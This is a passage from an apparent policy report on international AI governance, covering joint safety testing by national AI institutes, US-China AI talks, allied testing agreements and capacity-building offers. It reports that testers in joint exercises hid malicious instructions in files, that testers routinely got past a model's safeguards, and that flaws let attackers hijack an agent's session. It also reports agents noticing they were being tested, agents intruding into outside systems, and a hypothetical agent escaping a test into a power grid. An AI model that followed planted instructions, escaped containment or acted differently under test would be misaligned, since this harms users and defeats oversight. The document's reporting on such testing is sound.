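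The best evidence in the exercises for including more countries is that Singapore could run the software for everyone but needed people elsewhere to recognise unsafe answers in their own languages. But most languages had only a few checkers, and the results come from a single run, so small differences between languages mean little.

### The third joint test: AI agents

The same nine members took part in the third exercise, which tested AI agents. Its results came out at the network's meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate sets of tests.

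Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with 156 tasks in each. The tests added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. Two unnamed models acted as agents with simulated tools, such as a program for sending money. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. Others were harmless requests, but the agent would come across a malicious instruction hidden in a file or have to notice that it was about to send private data to the wrong person. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

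The larger, closed-weight model passed 46% of the tasks on average across languages, and the smaller open-weight model passed 23%. These rates are far below those for chat answers in the previous exercise, but they do not measure safety alone, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task and, in some cases, if it was unable to carry the task out. In English, such breakdowns affected about 30% of the harmless tasks. Some agents recognised that they were in a simulation.

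UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that two AI judges disagreed with the human checkers in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. The judges were too lenient in most languages. A government that relied on either judge alone would be wrong about roughly one case in four, and would usually err towards calling an agent safe.

Britain led the cybersecurity tests and ran them with the EU and Australia. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The institutes tested two open-weight models, labelled E and F, on 40 difficult hacking puzzles from one benchmark and 79 easier ones from another. They started from common settings, with ten attempts at each puzzle, and then changed one setting at a time.

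Most changes made little difference, though the choice of benchmark mattered most. Agents had almost no extra successes when the amount of text they could process was doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Greater randomness in the answers clearly hurt only one model, Model E in the full report but Model F in the British summary. Agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the results may understate their abilities.

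The number of attempts at each task could affect a safety decision. On the easier benchmark, Model F solved 45 of the 79 puzzles on some attempts but not on others, and Model E did the same with 39. If an agent succeeds at a dangerous task one time in five, a country that tries once has an 80% chance of missing this ability, compared with about 11% for a country that tries ten times. Two honest governments could easily reach opposite conclusions because one could pay for fewer attempts.

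The exercises show that institutes in different countries can make their results consistent if they share code, settings and records. They also show how much a single published score can leave out. None tested whether governments would agree on how to respond to a dangerous result. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, ran tests only in the first exercise.

### What members and non-members receive

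Membership does not give an institute access to unreleased models. In the mission statement, members plan to share results from their national tests "as appropriate", but they do not promise one another access to models or to every result. The British and American institutes have tested models before release under their own arrangements with developers, but the mission statement does not entitle other members, such as Kenya, to do the same.

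The Bletchley testing statement had been more generous in one respect, because its governments planned to share test results with other countries where a model would be deployed, as long as they could do so safely. Developers offer their leading models in most of the world, so the plan could have covered most governments, but the statement created no procedure for requesting results.

Non-members receive what the network publishes. The prompts from the second exercise are available online, along with Moonshot, the free software Singapore used. In July 2026 the network completed its first guide for outside testers, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It explains how to choose a benchmark, get a model's best performance, and find faults in the test itself. The guide could keep a small team from repeating Singapore's early mistake.

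The guide covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and the interpretation of results, although it refers to others' publications on some of these. Many of the most serious risks fall in these areas. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members will next focus particularly on agents.

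Some gaps will probably remain. Canada's institute, according to the same British report, favours openness about methods but would withhold material on successful jailbreaks and on biological, chemical or nuclear dangers. France's institute advises teams with few resources to begin with light tests and go deeper only if they find something worrying. A government outside the network could follow this advice with a downloaded open-weight model. But it would still need the developer's permission to test a closed model before release, which the network cannot grant.

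## Agreements between two governments

In April 2024, before the network of institutes existed, Britain and the United States agreed that their institutes would work together on testing models. Governments handle much of their most sensitive AI business in pairs like this. The United States deals this way with its allies and, more cautiously, with China.

### What two governments can settle, and for whom

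Two governments can exchange information that neither would give to all 193 UN member states, and they can design an agreement around their own interests. If one breaks the agreement, the other can stop cooperating without harming other countries, as in Barrett's example of two countries that share a lake.

Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union offer a useful model for warnings about AI. The two governments set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. The side whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. Both sides were to use the hotline for urgent messages.

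A more recent agreement between the United States and China had mixed results. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security firm FireEye, in *Red Line Drawn* (2016), found that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun about a year before the promise. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

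An agreement between two governments does nothing directly for other countries. A warning channel between the United States and China would not have warned Australia about the OpenAI agent that entered its health statistics database. Connecting every pair of UN members would take 18,528 channels, whereas a central office that relayed warnings would need only 193. The United States and China could also agree on how to test models before release, which would make people everywhere somewhat safer, but they could not make France or the United Arab Emirates apply the same tests.

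### From Geneva to Washington

Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. The American delegation raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on China's technology industry. The delegations issued no joint statement, and their governments announced no second round before Biden left office.

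Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when, according to both governments, they affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not. The statement is not legally binding and includes no way to check compliance. It also leaves both countries free to use AI in the systems that warn of an attack. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles would formally control the decision, but would depend heavily on the warning being correct.

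Talks resumed in a different setting under Donald Trump. On 20 September 2026, US and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for communicating concerns about AI, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). China's commerce ministry called that month's talks the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng and proposed that the governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

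Including AI in the trade talks gives it a regular place on the agenda and the attention of senior officials. But tariff disputes could then disrupt the discussion of AI, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The diplomats and security officials who met in Geneva probably know more about misread attacks than trade negotiators do.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which the two governments issued separate statements. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares them. Both announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would be "by November 2026", while China said "in November". The White House also called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and said the leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree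 to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement used "AI".

The difference in names would matter if either government later argued that an incident involved ordinary AI and so fell outside the channel. Neither statement defines an incident. The leaders also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, although *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes China's one-page account as light on details.

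### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. It is unclear whether officials also held the promised round of the AI dialogue. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had announced no separate date for it. Neither government appears to have since published an agenda, a list of participants or a joint text from such a round.

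The leaders' meeting may have been the November exchange. On 10 November Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the meeting lasted only an hour, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), and Trump's opening remarks alone covered Iran, oil shipments, trade and American farmers. That left little time to compare testing methods. There is no public evidence that the expected exchange on testing took place.

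The main reported result is a pledge on military AI. In a television interview on 20 November, Bessent said both leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers much more than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. The evidence for it is weaker, however, because it rests on one official's spoken description, while both governments included the Lima commitment in their written accounts. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the new pledge will work.

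The wording would also allow drones to choose every target in an operation, since a commander who approved the operation beforehand would count as "involved". Smaller operations might fall outside the pledge, although Bessent said in the same interview that humans should take part in "any military decisions".

A second, even less certain claim comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to establish basic safety limits but did not specify them. No official statement appears to confirm this. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which concerns the whole relationship. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December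 at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What each government wants

The American government wants early warning of serious incidents, but no limits on its own companies. Bessent presented the dialogue as a way to manage shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and expected it to cover human control of AI. Trump rejects global control of AI. Before the September meeting, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

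The two governments' public positions were no closer in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control. An incident channel suits both positions because it does not require any developer to slow down.

China also wants recognition as an equal. In September, Xinhua reported a foreign ministry statement that described the AI dialogue as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity" and repeated China's call for a central UN role. In November, another spokesperson opposed political or ideological divisions in developing and governing AI, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). Talks with Washington help China present itself as a responsible power and have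 had few drawbacks for it so far.

China's most concrete request is for looser controls on chip exports, which the United States tightened three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A larger bargain is difficult because the United States mainly wants information, China mainly wants hardware, and each regards what the other wants as an advantage it should keep. Exchanging warnings avoids this problem because both sides give and receive the same thing.

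### Risks that both countries share

Unofficial talks had already identified some common ground. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who spent seven years in a dialogue between American and Chinese experts, discussed their shared concern about AI-enabled cyber and biological threats. The biological threat is the simpler of the two because neither country could confine an engineered pandemic to the other. At the UN Security Council in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding ways for governments to verify each other's commitments.

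Cyberattacks are only partly a shared danger, because each government also spies on the other's networks. Both would gain from keeping criminals away from hospitals and power grids, but neither is likely to give up its own hacking tools. They also disagree about which models are dangerous. Bessent said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. Hugging Face's chief executive told the Security Council that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, his team could not use closed American models for defence because of their safeguards. The team used an open Chinese model instead.

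The clearest common interest is preventing an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and enters the control system of a Chinese power grid. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American computers and might have only hours to decide how to respond. A prompt call from American officials could give them a reason to wait, and would not require the United States to give up any military or commercial advantage.

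But to report the escape in time, a government depends on the developer to notice it, understand it and tell officials before the other country reacts. The channel therefore needs reporting arrangements inside each country as well as a telephone line between them.

### Why critics doubt the talks

In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche accepts that Cold War crisis contacts are a useful example, but objects that the United States and China have no shared criteria for which AI incidents warrant a warning and no common understanding of how to respond. The 1971 agreement settled much of this for nuclear accidents, but a possible nuclear detonation is far easier to define than a serious AI incident. The public statements on AI also do not specify who would staff the channel.

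Distrust is harder to fix than a missing definition, because an attacker has as much reason as an innocent government to call and say that an intrusion was an accident. In an invented example, Chinese officials initially think an intrusion is equally likely to be an attack or an accident. The American government sends a warning after 80% of accidents, and the developer fails to notice the rest. It also sends a false warning after half of its deliberate attacks. A warning therefore raises the probability of an accident only from 50% to about 62%. If warnings had to include technical records that are difficult to fake, the American government might send false ones after only 10% of attacks. A warning would then raise the probability to about 89%, provided the government still sent one after 80% of accidents.

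| Type of warning | Chance of an attack if a warning arrives | Chance of an attack if none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A message alone | 38% | 71% |
| A message with technical records | 11% | 82% |

Requiring evidence makes a warning much more reassuring, but it also makes silence more alarming. That is dangerous when a government is silent because a company has not noticed that its agent is missing. An agreement on the channel would need to let the country under attack call first and ask, and to oblige the other government to investigate. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. These would be a low-risk test of whether the two sides can cooperate at all, but records detailed enough to prove an accident may well be sensitive.

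Critics also point to China's past conduct. China suspended several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. If China treats communication as a favour that it can withdraw, the channel may close during a crisis, when both countries need it most.

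The American commitment may not last either. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A personal assurance is a weak basis for a system that should still work under their successors.

These objections justify expecting little from the channel in its present form, but not abandoning it. It requires almost no resources, and even an unreliable line is better than none if officials on both sides know its limits. Some experts told Wu that the September steps were important because working groups could keep problems from escalating. The critics' most useful demand is a written definition of an incident, which the governments could agree on without trusting each other much.

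### American agreements with allies

Allies can share testing work as well as warnings. Under the memorandum of April 2024, the British and American institutes planned to develop tests together, exchange staff and jointly test at least one public model. They soon went further and tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They reported in November 2024 that testers could routinely get around the Anthropic model's built-in safeguards.

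Such tests can lead to quick repairs. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how the American institute found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that uses a computer on a person's behalf. Combined with another technique, the flaws let an attacker take control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Expert testers with close access found a problem that a questionnaire would probably not have revealed. The fix benefited everyone who used the product, including people in countries whose governments didn't know about the test.

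However, the arrangement depends on the companies' consent. The memorandum does not oblige a developer to submit a model, or to delay its release if the institutes find a problem. Other governments learn only what the institutes or the companies decide to publish. The Anthropic report came out about four weeks after the model, so a government relying on the report would have had no warning before its citizens began using the model.

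In 2025 the Trump administration signed broader technology deals with Britain on 18 September, Japan on 28 October and South Korea on 29 October. All three cover AI alongside other fields, such as quantum computing. They call for the American institute to work more closely with its counterpart in each country, including on measuring what advanced models can do. They also promote technology exports, which were a much smaller part of the 2024 cooperation on testing. None is legally binding.

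The value of such a deal depends on the wider relationship between the two governments. In December 2025 the United States suspended its deal with Britain because it was dissatisfied with progress in trade talks, where the disputes included Britain's tax on digital companies and its food standards, which are unrelated to AI safety. Allied governments had closer contact with American testers than most of the world did, but the June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models showed that they had no guaranteed access to the models themselves.

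### How one warning travelled in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, two American companies disclosed in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet. They made the discovery while testing unreleased models, and it could affect every country with an internet connection. The companies had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, were not affected.

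The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and protects the US government's most sensitive ones, had already urged the operators of those sensitive networks on 2 December to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. The Record, a cybersecurity news service, reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. The British agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat.

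| Who learned of it | From whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Anthropic and OpenAI | Before anyone else outside the companies; exact date unclear |
| Operators of the most sensitive US networks | The NSA, as advice to move faster | 2 December |
| Britain's cybersecurity agency | US government | After the US government; exact date unclear |
| The public | Anthropic and OpenAI | 5 December |

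The table gives only the recorded order, so Britain may have received its briefing before or after the NSA's advice of 2 December. The operators may have known little about the reason for that advice. Britain relied on the American government to pass on the warning, although the British institute works closely with both companies.

There appears to be no public record of whether any other government received a briefing before 5 December. Australia, Canada and New Zealand are the most likely candidates because they share intelligence with the United States and Britain, but that is an inference. It is also unclear whether Japan or South Korea heard anything under their technology deals, or whether the United States told China. Bessent described the US-China channel as a way to report serious incidents involving either country's models. A discovery during a company's own tests may not count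 as an incident, even if it has larger consequences than a brief escape.

Telling few people at first was reasonable, because a leak could have helped attackers before anyone had replaced the affected systems. The companies also had to tell someone who could check the discovery and protect critical networks, and the American government was an obvious choice for American companies.

The first government to know also had a reason to delay telling others, because a weakness in widely used cryptography can help a country's spies even though it also endangers that country's banks. The United States has an official process for deciding whether to disclose a newly discovered flaw or keep it for intelligence work, but it is not publicly known whether officials used that process in this case. Nothing suggests that the American government tried to exploit the discovery, but other governments have no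 way to check.

A company can also warn customers before it warns its own government. In 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that the chipmaker Intel had told some customers, including Chinese companies, about serious flaws in its processors before it told the US government. No international rule required Intel to tell the government first, and none specified which governments Anthropic and OpenAI should warn.

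The harm to an uninformed government depends on what it can do with the public advice. The newer standards are freely available, so a ministry in Nairobi can start replacing its systems without a secret briefing. But replacing cryptography across a government takes years, and officials who do not know which algorithms are affected cannot tell which systems to replace first.

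## Sharing AI capacity: UN plans and rival offers

A ministry that has to replace its cryptography needs money and engineers more than a secret briefing. Many governments with little AI capacity would support safety rules more readily if the states and companies that want the rules also supplied computing power, training and good models. By December 2026 the UN had proposed a fund for this purpose, China had launched a new organisation, and the United States was offering to sell complete AI systems.

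### Access in return for restraint

On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit held by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country could apply them.

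Both sides could gain from such a deal. States that want strict rules would get them enforced in places where criminals can now run models unwatched, and governments that received trained investigators could also assign them to ordinary fraud cases. But neither side has much of what the other wants.

Poorer states have little to gain by offering restraint. Malawi would give up nothing by promising never to train a dangerous frontier model, so nobody would offer it anything in return. It could offer to police misuse on its own territory, and other countries could offer minerals, sites for data centres or a market. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the Bridgetown summit by video that access to markets should be conditional on agreeing to the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by then. Barbados, with fewer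 than 300,000 people, could not enforce such a condition alone because a company could leave, but the G77's 130 countries could enforce it if they acted together.

Companies own most of what rich governments would have to promise, including the leading models. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies hold 71% of the world's AI computing power. A government can permit exports, but to make them cheap it would have to subsidize the companies or force them to lower their prices. Timing is another obstacle, because a supplier can switch off a service in an afternoon, long before a country could reverse the laws it changed in return for access. Governments that remember how exporters narrowed the nuclear treaty's promise of access have good reason to ask for delivery before they change their laws.

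Competition between suppliers also weakens the bargain. Suppose a government values one supplier's offer at 10 points and a rival's at 8. Without the rival, the first supplier could attach safety conditions that reduce its offer's value by almost 10 points, and the government would still accept. If the rival offers its package without conditions, that limit falls to 2 points. If both suppliers attached the same conditions, the government could not avoid them by switching, and the limit would return to 10. A serious bargain with the G77 over safety would therefore probably require the United States and China to reach an understanding first.

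### The UN's fund and network

In 2024, the UN's advisory body recommended a global AI fund and a network of training centres. In the Global Digital Compact, member states then asked Secretary-General António Guterres to suggest ways to pay for such work. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* summarises his 2025 report. The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and give every country "an irreducible minimum capacity across skills, compute, data and models", together with a national AI strategy. Guterres sorted countries into tiers of capacity. The initial money would move a group from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years and help some reach tier 2.

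These sums are small for the number of countries that might claim them. If the UN divided $3 billion equally among 130 developing countries, each would receive about $23 million. A country that spent half of that on computing could install about 230 advanced chips, assuming $50,000 for each chip and its supporting equipment. A university could use that many to adapt existing models to local languages and test them, but they would be far too few to train a frontier model. If the total were $1 billion, each country could install fewer than 80 chips on the same assumptions.

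Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money voluntarily, with development banks as partners and companies as possible investors. In February 2026, Guterres told the New Delhi summit that the target was $3 billion, the top of his earlier range. He said this was less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company, which is true only of the few companies that take in more than $300 billion a year.

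The plan's main weakness is that payment is voluntary. The Montreal Protocol's fund collects money from richer parties on an agreed scale, and recipients use it to meet their treaty obligations. Donors to the AI fund would have no duty to pay, and the plan does not link the money to any safety obligation for recipients.

There appears to be no public record of any payment into the fund. According to Caixin Global, Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that the UN would soon make a specific proposal for it. In November, allAfrica still described the fund as his proposal. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to find the donors.

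The Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which is meant to help countries build expertise and share knowledge, has made more progress because it costs governments much less. The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports that more than 20 countries, including China, had named centres for it by July. A government can join by nominating an existing institute, so the number of centres is a better measure of willingness to cooperate than of new capacity.

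### China's new organisation

China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) within a year of proposing it. On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Guterres attended the ceremony (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026), but WAICO is independent of the UN.

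Eight more countries signed at the end of July. Five of them, including Iran and Vietnam, signed together on 31 July before a Chinese assistant foreign minister, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that monitors Chinese technical standards, lists all 37 signatories. By November, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* counted 38 founding members but did not identify the additional one.

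None of them is a full member yet, because the agreement needs three ratifications to take effect. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and EconoTimes reported four days later that China was the first signatory to do so. No other signatory seems to have ratified it by early December, so the agreement is probably not in force.

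Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO will have a Secretariat and a Council in which every member sits. The Council can decide only if two-thirds of the members are present. It must seek consensus, but if every effort fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 37 members, a quorum would be 25, and if all 25 voted, 17 votes would be enough. If all 37 voted, a decision would need 25 votes, so any 13 members could block it.

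China therefore has no formal veto, and the other members could outvote it. Its influence will come mainly from hosting the headquarters, supplying technology and probably paying a large share of the costs. Members will pay annual contributions based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, and the Council may also take account of a member's level of development. WAICO can earn money from projects and accept gifts from governments, companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the gifts do not distort WAICO's purposes. A Chinese AI company could thus pay for a training programme that uses its own models. Whether that counts as a distortion will depend on financial rules the Council has yet to write.

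Safety is one of WAICO's four purposes. Members are to address AI's "risks, challenges and impacts" together while promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI. The other purposes are to develop people-centred AI that is available to all, to expand cooperation in a non-discriminatory environment, and to make AI technology more accessible. Like the UN's civilian texts, the agreement does not cover military uses.

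WAICO's functions, as Magliveras lists them, are much more specific about trade and development than about the dangers of AI. WAICO is to match members that need technology with members that can supply it, build capacity, encourage open-source AI, and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards. It is also to promote global governance and cooperate with the UN and other organisations. None of these functions requires a member to test a model, report an accident or stop a release. Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually produce binding rules, but he doesn't present this as something the signatories have planned.

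At the Shanghai conference that opened the next day, President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. That is fewer than eight places a year per country if 130 countries share them equally. He also promised a weather-warning system for 30 countries and cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN. These would be useful, but Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked the conference for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Caixin Global's list of Xi's promises includes no specific amount of either.

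China can meet the request for models more easily than the one for computing power. Its companies already publish many open-weight models, which Guterres praised in Shanghai as valuable for the world, but China itself is short of advanced chips.

### Who signed and what else they belong to

The 37 signatories are 16 countries that SESEC counts as Asian (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Together they have about 3.3 billion people, or 40% of the world's population, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the signatories cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, which is too high for population.

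No OECD member has signed. The separation looks much less complete when other bodies are included, as the table shows.

| Body | Members | WAICO signatories among them |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | 38 | None |
| Governments that adhere to the OECD's AI principles | 47 (May 2024) | Brazil |
| Global Partnership on AI | 44 countries | Brazil, Senegal, Serbia |
| Hiroshima Friends Group | 70 | At least five: Cambodia, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Vietnam |
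| International network of AI institutes | 10 | Kenya |

The Friends Group is about twice as large as WAICO and includes most of the rich democracies. Kenya belongs to both. It could vote in WAICO's Council but has no vote on the Hiroshima code. However, the code contains specific actions for developers, and WAICO has no equivalent yet.

Georgia also signed both the Council of Europe's AI convention, in September 2024 according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, and WAICO's agreement, less than two years later. Governments that sign both are probably collecting offers, which is sensible for a country that depends on foreign technology.

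CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presented WAICO as a response to the Global South's call to close the gap in digital technology and AI. But by August, more than 100 G77 members had not signed. Even BRICS split, with China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Iran signing while India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates did not. Any state may apply and the agreement sets no political test, so the governments that did not sign evidently had other reasons. Some may be waiting to see whether WAICO has a budget.

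### American exports and chip controls

The United States mainly sells access to AI. President Trump's order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (July 2025) created a programme in which groups of companies propose complete AI packages for particular countries. A package includes chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The government gives the packages it selects diplomatic support and can help finance them through loans, guarantees and investment. One stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

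A complete package suits a government that has money but few specialists, because one group of suppliers is responsible for making everything work together. It also makes switching suppliers harder, since replacing the chips could mean replacing the software built around them. The offer is less useful to the poorest countries, because a loan for a data centre doesn't help much where officials are still short of reliable electricity, as in Somalia.

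Pax Silica, a group the US State Department launched in December 2025, deals with the supply chain behind these exports, from minerals to chip factories and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among its first signatories, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. None of the nine has signed WAICO's agreement. Each contributes something the United States wants, such as factories, capital, engineers or a large market, so a country with nothing like this to offer is in a weak position to join.

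Chip controls limit what all these countries can buy and resell. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have sorted countries into three groups: close partners with few limits, a large middle group with caps on purchases, and China and other adversaries with almost no access. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before its main limits applied. This removed the formal ranking of countries, but it also removed the published caps, so large purchases in some regions were left to separate negotiations.

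Those negotiations have produced the closest thing to a working deal that trades access to chips for restraint. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed two Gulf companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips if they met security and reporting requirements. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. But the restraint mostly concerns China's access to technology, and the companies have no general duty to train or release models safely. Each company's allowance is about 150 times the 230 chips that an equal share of the UN's fund might buy.

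Chinese developers had avoided the controls by renting American chips in other countries' data centres instead of importing them. The United States responded by requiring a licence, from 19 November, for advanced AI chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Malaysia, which has signed WAICO's agreement, had no vote on the rule, but data-centre owners there may now have to choose between American chips and large Chinese customers.

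The rule could also reduce access for people who have never dealt with a data centre. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all foreign computing power. A university in Dakar that relies on free Chinese models would then wait longer for improvements. From the American point of view, the delay is a benefit because it slows a rival and the spread of models that nobody can recall.

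### What users abroad lost in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. A presidential order that month had promised a voluntary framework, with government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) recounts the episode and concludes that the government created a licensing system in practice.

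The interruption lasted 19 days. Cloud computing contracts often promise 99.9% availability, which allows about nine hours of interruption a year, so this one was about fifty times the yearly allowance. A translator could use an older model for three weeks with little harm, but a bank that had built its fraud checks around one of the withdrawn models would have had to switch quickly, test the replacement and accept more errors in the meantime.

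Switching to another American company might not have solved the problem, because OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. As of early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Foreign buyers therefore cannot easily judge what might cause the next withdrawal.

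The episode exposes a conflict in the bargain that trades access for restraint. A government that can withdraw a model quickly can better stop a dangerous one, as many advocates of safety rules want, but the same power makes every foreign customer's access uncertain. Publishing the criteria for withdrawal, giving notice when the danger allows it, and letting foreign governments object would reduce the uncertainty without removing the power. None of the export offers is known to guarantee these measures.

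Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed at Bridgetown that her government, as the buyer, should also be able to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and said that this "has to be a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank. An emergency cutoff would protect Barbados from a faulty product, but would not help if the US government turned the product off.

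Open-weight models remove the risk of losing access, since nobody in the United States or China can delete a copy from a server in Barbados. The user still needs chips, electricity and staff to run the model, and has to find and fix its faults without depending on the developer. These models also appeal to criminals, because nobody can cut off their access either.

### Wider access or separate blocs

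Competition between the United States and China has probably widened access so far. Each wanted to prevent the other from winning customers, which gave China a reason to promise training places and the United States a reason to offer loans. A government that can credibly turn to a rival supplier is also more likely to get a good price.

| | UN fund | WAICO | American export programme |
|---|---|---|---|
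| Main offer | Basic skills, data, computing power and models | Training, open-source cooperation, matching buyers with suppliers | Complete packages of American technology |
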